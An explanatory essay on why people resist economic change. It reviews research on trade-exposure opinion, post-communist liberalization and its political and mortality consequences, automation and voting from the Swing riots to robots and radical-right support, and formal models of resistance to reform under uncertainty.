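If import competition turned communities against globalization, people in exposed places should have different opinions about it from people elsewhere. Ansolabehere and Aviña (2025), in *People not Places*, looked for such differences in 641,955 responses to American surveys from 2006 to 2023. They combined about 300 questions into four scales measuring support for immigration, trade, international cooperation and military action. They then compared these with conditions in each respondent's area, including exposure to Chinese imports, manufacturing job losses and the number of workers covered by petitions for trade-related aid.

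Almost all the links with trade exposure were negligible. People in counties that had a lot of manufacturing in 1990 were slightly less favourable to immigration, but losing those jobs later made little difference. Individual circumstances, such as being unemployed or belonging to a union, also mattered little. Party and ideology were much better predictors, especially of views on immigration. Ansolabehere and Aviña conclude that politicians turned globalization into a partisan issue and that voters then divided along party lines.

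These results count against the idea that imports made whole communities strongly protectionist, but they are weaker evidence against the studies of voting. Ansolabehere and Aviña examined opinions rather than votes. They also compared places at a given time without using an instrument, so their results are correlations.

Ansolabehere and Aviña call an effect negligible if it is below 0.05 on a scale that divides both exposure and opinion by two standard deviations. For a vote split about evenly between two sides, that threshold would be about five percentage points between places two standard deviations apart in exposure. The Brexit effect is about four points by that measure, so it could have counted as negligible even though it was large enough to take Britain out of the European Union. The effect on American presidential elections is smaller still.

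Votes can also change while opinions stay the same. Colantone and colleagues estimate that in the industrialised democracies they studied, the combined vote share of parties more protectionist or isolationist than their country's long-run norm rose from around 30% in the early 1990s to about 60% by the late 2010s. Like Walter, they found no general rise in protectionist opinion. Some of these voters may have been the existing sceptics she describes. Others may have voted against the government because their town was doing badly, which they could do without having an opinion on trade or blaming Chinese imports.

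## What followed the rapid liberalization of post-communist economies?

Chinese imports lowered prices and closed factories in the same years, but after communism ended in Central and Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, most losses came within a few years, while the gains often took a decade or longer. Their experience therefore shows how people respond to delayed gains, and is a weaker guide to changes that make a country richer from the start.

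Under communism, planners set prices and the state owned nearly every large firm. According to *Transition Economies* (2000), a brief from the International Monetary Fund, the new governments set out to free prices and trade, fight inflation, privatize state firms and write the laws that a market economy needs. Most economists agreed that prices and trade should be freed quickly, but they disagreed about how fast to privatize large firms.

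Poland freed most prices and opened to foreign trade in January 1990. Latvia freed its prices in stages in 1991 and 1992, as it left the Soviet Union. Russia freed most prices in January 1992 and transferred more than 15,000 firms to private owners by 1994.

### How long the gains took

The table gives rounded official figures for the three countries.

| | Poland | Latvia | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
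| Price rise in the main year of liberalization | 250% (1990) | 960% (1992) | 2,500% (1992) |
| Lowest output, with 1989 as 100 | 82 (1991) | 50 (1993) | 56 (1998) |
| Year output regained its 1989 level | 1996 | about 2006 | about 2007 |

The average post-communist economy shrank every year from 1990 to 1995, according to figures in Joel Hellman's *Winners Take All* (1998). Russian output fell in eight of the nine years from 1990 to 1998. Poland was the exception, as its output fell for only two years. The IMF (2000) reported that by 1999 only Poland and three other countries had passed their old level of output.

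Official figures exaggerate the collapse in output. *The Myth of Output Collapse After Communism* (Carnegie Endowment, 2000) gives several reasons, including unreported private business and factories that had been destroying value. If a plant used $100 of steel and parts to make a tractor worth at most $80 to any buyer, closing it would make the country $20 richer for each tractor not built, but the statistics would show a fall in output. Even after corrections for such problems, the gap between the best and worst performing economies remains very large.

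Households also lost less than the output figures suggest. *(Un)Happiness in Transition* (Guriev and Zhuravskaya, 2009) reports that average consumption per person in post-communist countries fell by a little over 10% between 1990 and 1995. It had returned to its 1990 level by 2000 and was 34% above that level by 2004.

Some people lost far more than others. Polish unemployment rose from almost nothing to about 16% by the end of 1993. Unemployment rose more slowly in Russia because firms kept many workers they no longer needed, though they often paid them months late. The Baltic states had the highest unemployment in the former Soviet Union.

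Income inequality grew almost everywhere. The usual measure, the Gini coefficient, runs from 0 when everyone has the same income to 100 when one person has everything. Between 1987–88 and 1993–94, the region's average coefficient rose from 24 to 32, and Russia's doubled. The richest fifth of Russians increased their share of national income by 20 percentage points. In Poland, earnings became much more unequal, but pensions and benefits offset most of the change. The IMF notes that these payments went mainly to middle-class people who stood to lose from the reforms, rather than to the poorest, and that they may have won over those most able to block the reforms.

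### Voters removed the reformers but kept the reforms

Poland's reformers lost their first big election within a year of launching their reforms. In the presidential vote of November 1990, Tadeusz Mazowiecki, the prime minister who had introduced the reforms, came third with 18%. He finished behind Lech Wałęsa, the leader of the Solidarity trade union, and Stanisław Tymiński, a businessman from Canada who had been almost unknown in Poland a few months earlier.

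In Poland's September 1993 election, an alliance led by former communists and the Polish Peasant Party, once the communists' junior partner, together won 303 of the 460 seats in the lower house with only 36% of the vote. About a third of all votes went to parties that fell below the new threshold for entering parliament, many of them on the right, so the seat count exaggerates the swing. But the two winners' combined share of the vote had still risen from 21% in 1991. The Polish economy had been growing for more than a year by then, but unemployment was still rising.

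Something similar happened in much of the region. By Hellman's count, voters removed reform governments in six of the 11 countries that had reformed most. These votes count as a political backlash because they punished the people responsible for the change. But the new governments reversed very little. On a World Bank scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means fully liberalized, Hellman found only two declines across all post-communist countries up to 1994, both from 0.9 to 0.8. The new Polish government slowed the sale of large firms. In Hungary and Lithuania, socialists who had beaten the reformers later cut inflation with harsh budgets of their own.

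One reason the reforms lasted may be that most voters wanted to join Western Europe. David Lipton, who worked on the early Polish reforms, writes in the foreword to *25 Years of Transition* (Roaf, Atoyan and colleagues, 2014) that each new government judged its policies by whether they would lead back to Europe. That goal ruled out a return to price controls, whatever people thought of the reformers.

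Russians were surprisingly patient at first. In a referendum in April 1993, after prices had risen more than 25-fold in 1992 alone, 53% of voters approved of the government's economic policy. In the parliamentary election that December, however, Vladimir Zhirinovsky's nationalist party came first in the party vote with 23%, while the main reform party won under 16%. The economy was not the only issue in that election, because two months earlier President Boris Yeltsin had dissolved the previous parliament and ordered tanks to fire on its building.

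The Communists came first in the next parliamentary election, in December 1995, with 22% of the party vote. In the 1996 presidential election, Yeltsin led their candidate, Gennady Zyuganov, by only three percentage points in the first round, then won the second by 54% to 40%. His victory can't be read simply as consent to the reforms, because national television openly favoured him and some of his campaign money came from bankers who had just acquired shares in the country's best oil and metal companies. They got the shares through "loans for shares", a scheme in which the government borrowed from well-connected banks and let them keep the shares it had pledged as security.

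In Latvia, the main party of reform won 32% of the vote in 1993 and 15% in 1995. More than a quarter of residents couldn't vote in either election because they weren't Latvian citizens. They had moved there under Soviet rule or were born to people who had. Many of them had worked in the Soviet-era factories that were now closing, so the election results probably understate how much anger the reforms caused.

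### Early winners who wanted the reforms to stop

Most economists had expected the losers to be the main threat to reform. They assumed that incomes would fall before rising, in a J-shaped curve, and that voters would end the reforms when incomes were lowest. Some concluded that governments should keep power away from the losers until the gains arrived.

Hellman argued that the greater obstacle was a small group who had already gained. Suppose a government allows oil exports but holds the domestic price at $20 a tonne when the world price is $120. A state oil company manager who exports 10,000 tonnes makes $1 million without producing anything extra. He supports the free trade that made this possible, but he will fight the next reform, because freeing the domestic price would wipe out his profit.

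Bankers, local officials and new owners of state firms were in a similar position. Each had a reason to support the first few reforms and block the rest, because half-finished reform gave these few people very large gains and spread the cost over everyone else. Tariff cuts usually have the opposite effect, with a few people losing a lot and many gaining a little.

If Hellman is right, countries that reformed only partly should have done worse than those that reformed fully or hardly at all. He divided countries unaffected by war into four groups.

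| Extent of reform | Output in 1994, with 1989 as 100 | Rise in Gini coefficient, 1987–88 to 1993–94 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 83 | 18% |
| Fairly high | 65 | 43% |
| Fairly low | 57 | 53% |
| Slow | 72 | 30% |

The two middle groups had the deepest recessions and the largest increases in inequality, as Hellman predicted. Countries with more political rights also reformed more, with a correlation of 0.78. He argues that elections and broad coalitions let the losers restrain the winners, so giving the losers more power helped reform to continue.

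The data can't establish that, as Hellman acknowledges. Countries close to Western Europe tended to have fairer elections, deeper reforms and milder recessions, and their location could account for all three. Within Eastern Europe, or within the former Soviet Union, the link between liberalization and output is much harder to see. Uzbekistan reformed slowly and lost only about 18% of its output between 1990 and 1995, less than any of the Baltic countries. However, the Carnegie Endowment finds that the link between reform and economic performance is stronger after correcting the official output figures. Latvia also fits Hellman's theory poorly, since it reformed quickly while denying the vote to many of the people who lost from the reforms.

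*The Political Economy of Simultaneous Transitions* (Slantchev, 2005) tests both theories on 25 countries. High unemployment did not endanger reform, and democracies did at least as well as other governments even when unemployment was high. But Slantchev measured the success of reform by inflation and growth, which depend on much more than policy. He also could not measure the winners' influence. So there is good evidence that losers rarely stopped the reforms, but the evidence that winners stopped them comes mostly from individual cases, such as Russia's bankers.

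### What people thought of the change by 2006

In 2006, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development and the World Bank surveyed 28,000 people in 28 post-communist countries. 35% said their country's economy was better than in about 1989, and 49% said it wasn't. In Hungary, one of the most successful reformers, 75% said it wasn't. In Belarus, which had reformed very little, 68% thought the country was better off.

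Survey respondents also chose what should happen to most privatized companies: leave them with their owners, leave them there if the owners paid what the assets were worth, return them to the state for good, or return them to the state and sell them again more openly. In *Who Wants To Revise Privatization?*, Denisova, Eller and colleagues (2009) counted the last two answers as support for revising privatization. On average, 46.7% of respondents chose one of these, with national shares ranging from 24.8% in the Czech Republic to 67.8% in Azerbaijan.

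Many of these people had no objection to private ownership. *Who Wants to Revise Privatization and Why*, an earlier paper by Denisova and colleagues on the same survey, reports that most respondents preferred to leave firms in private hands. People who had suffered hardship in the 1990s were more likely to want a revision, mainly because they thought privatization had been unfair. Someone who had gone months without wages while the factory manager became its owner might well want the factory resold at an honest auction.

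Entrepreneurs and professionals were four to five percentage points less likely than others to want a revision, as you would expect of people whose skills are worth more in a market economy. But this difference appeared only in countries with stronger democracy and better government. Denisova and colleagues think this is because officials in autocratic or corrupt governments could take away whatever skilled people earned. The comparison covers fewer than 30 countries, which differ in many other ways.

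People in post-communist countries were also unusually dissatisfied with their lives. Guriev and Zhuravskaya used surveys that ask people to rate their satisfaction from 1 to 10. After accounting for income, inflation, unemployment and other factors, they found that people in these countries scored 1.4 points lower than people elsewhere in the late 1990s and 1.1 points lower around 2000. The gap was wider among older people, whose skills and experience had lost much of their value.

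About a third of a point of the gap arose because the surveys reached too few well-off people in these countries. In one set of estimates, worse public services and more volatile national incomes accounted for about half of the gap in the late 1990s. Some of the causation could also run the other way, since unhappy people may earn less or lose their jobs more often.

*Happiness Convergence in Transition Countries* (Guriev and Melnikov, 2018) found that the gap in life satisfaction between post-communist and comparison countries had closed by 2016, partly because people in the comparison countries had become less satisfied. Most of the improvement in post-communist countries was among young, educated people on middle incomes. Satisfaction did not recover most among the elderly people who had lost most in the 1990s, many of whom had died by then.

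### The dispute over deaths

Many people died prematurely in the early 1990s, a loss that national income doesn't measure. Between 1990 and 1994, the rate of premature death among men rose by 68% in Russia and 63% in Latvia, according to figures in *Geographical divides in male premature mortality in the CEE–FSU European region*. Researchers agree that the increase was real and that heavy drinking was a major immediate cause, but they disagree about whether privatization was to blame.

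In *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis* (2009), Stuckler, King and McKee compared countries and found that death rates among adult men rose by 12.8% where governments had privatized many firms at once. They suggested that privatized firms laid off workers, some of whom then drank more or fell ill. Critics replied that Poland had also liberalized very quickly, without a rise in deaths like Russia's. But Poland privatized its large firms slowly, which weakens this objection.

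Earle and Gehlbach (2010), in *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis*, made a more damaging criticism. They recalculated the measure of privatization, allowed a short delay before privatization could affect health, and let each country's death rate follow its own trend. Any one of these changes greatly weakened the link between privatization and deaths, and any two removed it or made it negative. Earle and Gehlbach also found no sign that privatization had raised deaths across Russian regions, and little evidence that it had raised unemployment. Allowing for separate trends can hide a real effect that builds up slowly, but that doesn't explain why the other two changes also weakened the link.

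Stuckler, King and McKee then joined a larger team that collected better data. *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) covered 20 Russian towns that each depended on one large employer. In ten, the employer had passed at least 90% of its shares to private owners within two years. The team matched each of these with a similar town where privatization had been slower, and asked residents about the lives and deaths of their relatives.

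By the end of 1998, 534 of the 5,018 men in the towns that privatized quickly had died (10.6%), compared with 656 of 7,068 in the towns that privatized slowly (9.3%). After adjusting for age, drinking, smoking and other differences, the team estimated that fast privatization raised men's death rate by 13% (95% confidence interval 1% to 26%). This is the best evidence for a link, but it is not conclusive. A few towns with high death rates for other reasons could produce a gap this large, and people were recalling events from about 20 years earlier.

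Another explanation is that the deaths had been postponed. In 1985, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev began a campaign against alcohol, and deaths fell. Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller (2012), in *The Gorbachev Anti-Alcohol Campaign and Russia's Mortality Crisis*, argue that the end of this campaign explains a large share of the later rise. Azarova, Scheiring and colleagues (2021), in *Did Alcohol Policy Really Cause the Postsocialist Mortality Crisis?*, reply that the pattern disappears outside a group of eastern regions, in areas with about 80% of Russia's population. But they chose that group partly by looking for the regions that most affected the result, and leaving out such regions will weaken almost any correlation. Their better argument is that deaths also rose among middle-aged men in Hungary, which had no such campaign.

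### East Germany had the money and Poland had the growth

If money could make people accept sudden change, it should have done so in East Germany. West Germany extended its currency to the east in July 1990 and converted wages one to one, which most eastern firms could not afford. Industrial output fell by more than half within about a year, and roughly a third of all jobs disappeared in the early 1990s. But easterners joined one of the world's most generous welfare states. Net transfers since 1990 probably exceed €1.5 trillion, or nearly €100,000 for each of the 16 million people living there at the time. Pensioners, who fared badly in most post-communist countries, did well in the east.

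The transfers did not win lasting political support. The successor to the East German communist party won 11% of the eastern vote in the 1990 federal election and about 22% in 1998. Many easterners later turned to Alternative for Germany (AfD), a radical-right party founded in 2013. In the February 2025 federal election, the AfD came first in all five eastern states with 32% to 39% of the vote, compared with 21% nationwide.

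It is hard to know how much of this goes back to the 1990s. The AfD campaigns mainly against immigration, and many of its eastern voters are too young to remember the factory closures. Millions of people, many of them young and educated, have moved west since 1990, changing the eastern electorate. The reaction might also have been much worse without the transfers, but there is no way to observe that. Still, the east has become the AfD's stronghold, which suggests that transfers on this scale were not enough to secure lasting consent.

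Poland received far less help but grew for longer, with output rising every year from 1992 to 2019. Roaf and colleagues report that its income per person, adjusted for prices, rose from a third of Germany's when the reforms began to just over half by 2013. The former communists, who had gained most from the discontent of 1993, fell from 41% of the vote in 2001 to 11% in 2005.

Yet in 2015, Law and Justice, a nationalist party that accused a corrupt elite of hijacking the country after 1989, won 38% of the vote and a majority in parliament. It introduced a large child benefit, lowered the retirement age and brought a major bank back under state control, but it kept Poland in the European Union and left most of the market economy alone. It lost power in 2023, although the candidate it backed won the presidency in 2025. Growth seems to have led most Poles to accept the market economy but not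 to forgive the people who introduced it.

Growth did not steadily make Poles more content. In the early 1990s, they tended to see rising inequality as a sign of new opportunities. By the second half of the decade, when the economy was growing quickly, many resented it. Poles were also no more satisfied with their lives in 2006 than around 2000, although the surveys asked the question differently.

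## Has automation provoked the same reaction as trade?

Automation has probably cost more jobs in rich countries than trade has. It led to riots in early industrial England, and in the 2010s it seems to have won votes for Donald Trump and Europe's radical right. But few modern politicians have campaigned against machines, and some voters who lose from automation seem to respond by supporting limits on trade or immigration.

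### Machine breakers in England

English workers attacked machines many times during the Industrial Revolution. The best known, the Luddites, smashed textile machinery between 1811 and 1813 but did not stop its spread. The government sent 12,000 troops against them, a larger army than Wellington took to the Peninsular War in 1808, according to *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018).

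Ordinary workers gained little from the new technology of the early Industrial Revolution. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46%, but real wages rose by only 14%. Working hours rose by about 20%, so real pay per hour fell by roughly 5%. Profits' share of national income doubled. A weaver who was 20 in 1780 would have been 80 before most workers saw much benefit. But some economic historians think real wages were already improving in the 1820s.

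Frey and colleagues blame much of this stagnation on the collapse of handloom weaving and other manual trades. Factories created jobs, but children held about half of those in textiles by the 1830s. The new jobs often went to different people from those who had lost the old ones, as in the American towns that lost factories to Chinese competition.

The "Captain Swing" riots, the largest wave of unrest in English history, began among farm workers in Kent in August 1830. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. A horse-powered machine let each worker thresh about five times as much, so farmers needed far fewer workers. Rioters burned property, attacked officials and broke machines in more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties. The army eventually restored order, and a special court passed 252 death sentences.

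A poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium also contributed to the riots. To isolate the effect of the machines, *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) uses old newspapers and farm surveys to locate threshing machines across 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded machine and in 13.6% of those without one.

That gap could be misleading, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type as an instrument for machine adoption. Early machines could profitably thresh only wheat, which was hard to grow in Britain's heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines, and about half as many riots, as parishes with no heavy soil. The two kinds of parish had been equally peaceful before 1830, so the machines are a likely explanation for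 the difference in riots.

The size of the effect is less certain. By the soil method, each extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots, while a plain comparison gives less than 0.4. Missing records probably account for much of this difference. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspaper advertisements had mentioned machines in only 36 of them. If the records include only one in nine machines everywhere, the soil estimate falls to about 0.7 riots per actual machine.

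Labourers were less likely to riot over machines if they had other ways to make a living. In the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing centre, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the other half. It was also weaker where landowners had enclosed less of the common land, on which labourers often kept a cow or some sheep. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive because they come from comparisons that don't use the soil instrument.

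### Robots and recent elections

Frey and colleagues studied whether robots helped Trump in 2016. They used a shift-share measure of each commuting zone's exposure to the robots that American industries added between 2011 and 2015. The Republican vote share rose more between 2012 and 2016 in counties with higher exposure. This remained true when they compared counties within the same state, controlled for trade and offshoring, and used robot adoption in other countries as an instrument.

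Frey, Berger and Chen calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency, if exposure to robots had not increased in the years before the 2016 election. Autor and colleagues concluded that she would also have won these states if the China shock had been smaller. Both can be right, because the results were so close that removing any one of several causes could have changed them.

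The United States had only about 1.7 industrial robots per thousand workers in 2015, which makes such a large effect a little surprising. Robots are most common in car and metal factories, and towns that depend on those industries may have turned to Trump for other reasons. The controls reduce this problem but can't rule it out.

*Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) measured each person's exposure to automation in Western Europe. Regional averages can hide the effects of automation, because a robot may replace one worker and raise the pay of another in the same town. As in the studies of imports, a person's current job is also a poor guide to past losses.

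They instead estimated what job each person would probably have had before robots arrived. Suppose 40% of men with a certain age, education and home region used to work on assembly lines, which scores 0.8 for ease of automation, and the other 60% drove lorries, which scores 0.2. A man with that background would have a vulnerability of 0.44 (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2). A woman in the same town whose background pointed to office work, which scores 0.1, would have a vulnerability of 0.1. They then combined these vulnerability scores with how fast the country was adopting robots.

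Anelli and colleagues applied this method to 13 countries between 1999 and 2015. People more exposed to automation were more likely to support the radical right, even after the researchers controlled for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status and exposure to globalization. The World's *The Italian job* (2022) puts the effect at a 2.8-percentage-point rise in the probability of voting for a radical-right party, from a baseline of 4.8%. This can't be compared directly with the 0.7-point effect of Chinese imports, because one estimate is based on differences between individuals and the other on differences between regions.

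Age, education and region can affect votes for reasons unrelated to automation. Men who left school early might have moved to the radical right anyway, so the result depends on how well the study separates the effect of automation from these other factors. The result does fit with other evidence from interviews. In a 2019 working paper by Anelli and colleagues, people exposed to automation had a more negative view of the economy, were less satisfied with democracy and felt less able to influence politics.

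Stanig told PsyPost that he suspects the decline of trade unions partly explains why voters exposed to automation turned right rather than left (*Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*). At the time, he and his co-authors were still collecting the data to test this.

Other work finds less similarity between reactions to automation and trade. *Automation Trade and Political Outcomes*, a set of slides, reports that automation and imports had opposite effects on American political donations, and that only the China shock made donations more polarised.

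### The people who gained from computers

Automation also creates winners. Aina Gallego, Thomas Kurer and Nikolas Schöll followed British workers from 1997 to 2017 and compared them by how much their industries invested in computers and software. Workers with moderate or high education gained from this investment and became more likely both to vote and to vote Conservative.

Automation also benefits some ordinary employees. An accounts manager whose new software makes her more productive may get a modest raise every year and see no reason to disrupt the system that provides it. In *The source of economic shocks matters for their political outcomes*, Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc (2025) suggest that such voters help explain why automation is a less attractive target for politicians than offshoring, in which a company moves production abroad.

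The gains from computers may also be easier to notice than the small savings most households get from trade, because someone who uses a computer all day can see the connection between technology and a better job.

### Why machines draw less anger than foreigners

The economist James Ingram told a story about an entrepreneur who opens a factory that seems so advanced it needs hardly any workers. The country celebrates the entrepreneur until a journalist discovers that the factory sends the work abroad and imports the finished goods. The public is furious, although prices and jobs at home have not changed.

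Politicians also treat trade and automation differently. By April 2020, Trump had used the words "trade" or "tariff" in at least 528 tweets, and "automation", "robot" or "technology" in only 29, according to *Why Populists Neglect Automation* (Chaudoin and Mangini, 2021). His 2016 campaign made a national issue of a furnace factory in Indianapolis that planned to move work abroad. But when the grocery chain Kroger opened a warehouse in Ohio with more than a thousand robots in 2021, a union leader complained and the state's politicians did not take up the issue.

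Offshoring may provoke more backlash than automation partly because it is easier to see. A factory may close in a single day when production moves abroad, while robots can take over one task at a time as older workers retire. Wu (2018) argues in *Misattributed Blame* that offshoring may also get more news coverage because it is more visible, and that people overestimate globalization and underestimate the risk technology poses to them. Colantone adds in a Bocconi University article that firms that buy robots tend to be successful, whereas import competition caused entire industrial districts to decline.

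Each threshing machine stood on a particular farm and took away the main winter income of the largest group of workers in most English counties. Caprettini and Voth contrast this with the slow disappearance of telephone operators and secretaries, who were a small part of the workforce.

Ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because many Americans knew that machines were replacing jobs and favoured doing something about it. In a 2014 survey of Americans aged 25 to 54 who were out of work, 35% said technology replacing jobs was one reason, and 32% mentioned jobs going overseas. In 2017, 58% of Americans said there should be limits on how many jobs businesses can give to machines, even if the machines are better and cheaper.

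Survey experiments test whether people react differently to the same job loss depending on its cause. Baccini and colleagues asked 3,505 Americans to imagine that a local company was laying off 1,000 people. The survey randomly attributed the layoffs to a move abroad, new technology or bankruptcy. Respondents then rated, from 0 to 10, whether politicians should prevent such layoffs. The average rating was 1.4 points higher for offshoring than for bankruptcy, and 0.85 points higher for automation than for bankruptcy.

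Respondents also rated different kinds of leader. Support for leaders who ignore rules, use force or put local people first even if this upsets others averaged 5.01 after bankruptcy, 5.06 after automation and 5.23 after offshoring. Only the offshoring effect was statistically significant, and it was small. Neither automation nor offshoring raised support for political outsiders or for politicians who "listen to the people", perhaps because support for the latter was already very high. The survey ended in January 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so people may answer differently now.

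### A preference for goods made at home

Chaudoin and Mangini think nationalism explains the difference. In their model, a government can respond in two ways to a change that brings an aggregate gain but hurts some people. It can block part of the change with a tariff or a limit on machines, which reduces both the gains and the losses. Or it can let the change happen and compensate the losers, though this wastes some money. People who care only about incomes choose the mix that wastes the least.

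Economic nationalists also want their country to export more and import less, so they value a tariff both for protecting jobs and for cutting imports. A limit on robots protects jobs too, but it harms an industry in which the United States is strong. The model therefore predicts that nationalists will lean towards tariffs when jobs go abroad and towards compensation when American machines replace workers. It also predicts that they will be more willing to restrict foreign machines.

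To test this, Chaudoin and Mangini showed 3,154 Americans one of four versions of a news article about layoffs at a General Motors plant in Michigan. Respondents then rated their support for higher unemployment benefits, tariffs on cars and limits on automation. The table shows the estimated share of their total support that went to each policy in the survey's second wave.

| Where the jobs went | Unemployment benefits | Tariffs | Limits on automation |
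|---|---|---|---|
| To American-made technology | 39.5% | 32.3% | 28.2% |
| To foreign-made technology | 37.4% | 32.0% | 30.5% |
| To another US state | 37.7% | 32.8% | 29.4% |
| Abroad | 36.4% | 33.8% | 29.8% |

The first two rows give the best support for the model. In both, workers lost the same jobs to the same kind of technology, but respondents put more weight on limiting automation when foreign companies had developed the technology. The evidence on tariffs is weaker because their share was only one point higher when jobs went abroad than when they went to another state, which could easily be chance. All the differences are small, and benefits were the most popular response in every group.

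Another explanation is that people care about which group loses. In *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects*, an earlier paper based on the same survey, Baccini and colleagues asked respondents to guess how many of the 1,000 laid-off workers would be non-white. Offshoring raised support for leaders who break rules or use force, mainly among respondents who expected most of the laid-off workers to be white. The effect was about 0.4 points larger for someone who guessed 200 non-white workers than for someone who guessed 600. Respondents' guesses had no statistically significant link to their reactions to automation.

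Baccini and colleagues argue that because offshoring benefits foreign workers, an identifiable group of outsiders, it worries people who think their own group is losing ground. This resembles the argument that voters are defending their social status. But both estimates are imprecise, and the gap between offshoring and automation could be due to chance. People's guesses may also reflect political views they already held. In the 2025 version, Baccini and colleagues offer group identity as only one of three possible explanations and report that respondents' own race made little difference to their reactions.

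### Blaming trade for what machines did

People who worry about automation can still vote for tariffs. In a 2020 experiment, Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik found that reading about layoffs caused by technology made Americans more supportive of import protection, though less than reading about offshoring did. IFOW's *Misattributed blame*, a summary of Wu's later research, reports that Americans at greater risk from automation were also more hostile to immigration and free trade.

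People who respond to automation by seeking restrictions on foreigners may be mistaken about who is to blame, or they may be trying to protect the jobs that remain. Wu (2023), in *Restrict foreigners, not robots*, points out that most Americans like technology even though they worry about losing jobs to it. A machinist who expects robots to take half the jobs in his trade, but doesn't want to ban them, might reasonably hope that fewer imports or immigrants would leave more of the remaining jobs for people like him. When Wu's experiment drew attention to jobs lost to technology, Republicans became more likely to demand tighter restrictions on foreigners, according to National Affairs' *Onshoring*. But in a 2019 experiment cited by Chaudoin and Mangini, "No Rage Against the Machines", information about automation had little effect on Americans' views of trade or redistribution.

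Election results are a poor guide to what made voters angry. Suppose a town loses 300 jobs to robots and 100 to imports, and 200 of its voters switch to a candidate who promises tariffs. Machines caused three-quarters of the losses, but the result looks like a revolt against trade. If no candidate offers to limit robots, nobody can tell from the result how many of the 200 would have preferred that. Trump barely mentioned technology in 2016, and the politicians who proposed taxing robots, such as Bill de Blasio in the United States and Benoît Hamon in France, ran unsuccessfully for president.

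Robots and imports often affect the same manufacturing areas, so a study that measures only imports may attribute some of the robots' effect on voting to imports. A study that measures only robots can make the opposite error.

When voters respond to automation by voting for tariffs, they may not get the jobs they want. Many companies treat offshoring and automation as alternative ways to cut costs. A tariff that stops a company from moving its factory abroad might lead it to replace the workers with robots instead.

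## Why do people resist changes from which they may gain?

People often oppose a change before they know how it will affect them, and some of those who oppose it would have gained.

Theories of why people resist such changes differ on when opposition should occur. Uncertainty about who will gain produces opposition mainly before a change starts. A temporary fall in living standards produces it during the change, and disappointed hopes produce it later, sometimes after years of growth. Loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain, can cause opposition at any stage.

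### How a majority can vote against its own gain

Suppose 100 workers vote on whether to open their country to trade. Forty work in exporting industries and are sure to gain 20% of a year's pay each. Of the other 60, 20 will find better jobs in those industries and gain the same amount, while 40 will each lose that much. Everyone knows these numbers, but none of the 60 knows whether they will win or lose. Economists call this individual-specific uncertainty.

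Each of the 60 has one chance in three of gaining and two in three of losing, so each expects to lose about 0.067:

(20 × 0.2 − 40 × 0.2) ÷ 60 = −0.067

| Workers | Number | Actual result | Vote before the change | Vote after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure to gain | 40 | +0.2 | For | Keep |
| Will gain but don't know it | 20 | +0.2 | Against | Keep |
| Will lose but don't know it | 40 | −0.2 | Against | Reverse |

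The change loses by 60 votes to 40, although 60 people would have gained and total income would have risen by 4. If the government had imposed the change and held the vote a few years later, people would have voted 60 to 40 to keep it.

Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, used this example to explain why voters turn down changes that would make most of them richer. Their voters are rational and don't mind risk. The result depends on every vote counting equally. If people who cared more could gain more influence at no cost, for instance by lobbying, any change that raised total income would pass. The winners could promise to share their gains, but after the change they would be the majority and could break the promise.

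In this example, a backlash after the change would probably fail. The 40 losers now know who they are and may protest, but the 20 workers who had feared losing now know they gained. Fernandez and Rodrik point to Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s, where authoritarian governments freed trade against the wishes of business. Business later became the policy's firmest defender. These cases fit the theory, but they show only business owners changing their minds. Workers who lost had few safe ways to object.

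Uncertainty can also lead people to accept a change and then regret it. Suppose 10 workers know they will gain 0.3. Of the other 90, 20 will gain 0.3 and 70 will lose 0.067, but none of them knows which group they are in. Each of the 90 expects to gain about 0.015, so everyone votes for the change, and afterwards 70 want to reverse it. Fernandez and Rodrik argue that uncertainty still favours the status quo in the long run, because voters can reverse a change that turns out to hurt most of them. When they reject a change, nobody finds out who would have gained, so they have no reason to vote differently next time.

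### People who have adapted may want to keep the change

In a 2004 comment on Fernandez and Rodrik's *Resistance to Reform*, Ciccone showed that uncertainty doesn't always favour the status quo, even in their model of trade. Suppose 100 workers in a shrinking industry could each earn $5,000 a year more for two years by moving to a growing one. They would have to take a $4,000 course before learning whether moving costs another $1,000 or another $7,000. Anyone who stays loses $1,000 a year.

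The 60 workers who face the higher cost would vote against the change if they knew this, because they would spend $11,000 to gain $10,000. When no worker knows their own cost, each has a 40% chance of gaining $5,000 and a 60% chance of losing $1,000. That is an expected gain of $1,400, so they all vote for the change, take the course and move. A year later the money is spent, so all 100 would vote to keep the change, including the 60 who would have rejected it if they had known their costs.

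Ciccone also notes that uncertainty can help a change win votes when everyone shares it. If the 40 exporters in the first example had been as unsure as the other workers, each of the 100 would have expected to gain 0.04, and all of them would have voted for the change.

Laboratory tests of whether uncertainty makes people resist reform have had mixed results. Cason and Mui, in *Uncertainty and Resistance to Reform in Laboratory Participation Games*, made political participation costly and found that uncertainty still made reform less common. Paetzel, Sausgruber and Traub (2014), in *Social Preferences and Voting on Reform*, found no overall bias towards the status quo. They put people in groups of five and gave each person 240 points. In one version, two members would each gain 126 points from a reform. The other three did not know which one of them would gain 126 points and which two would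 each lose 69, so each had an expected loss of 4 points.

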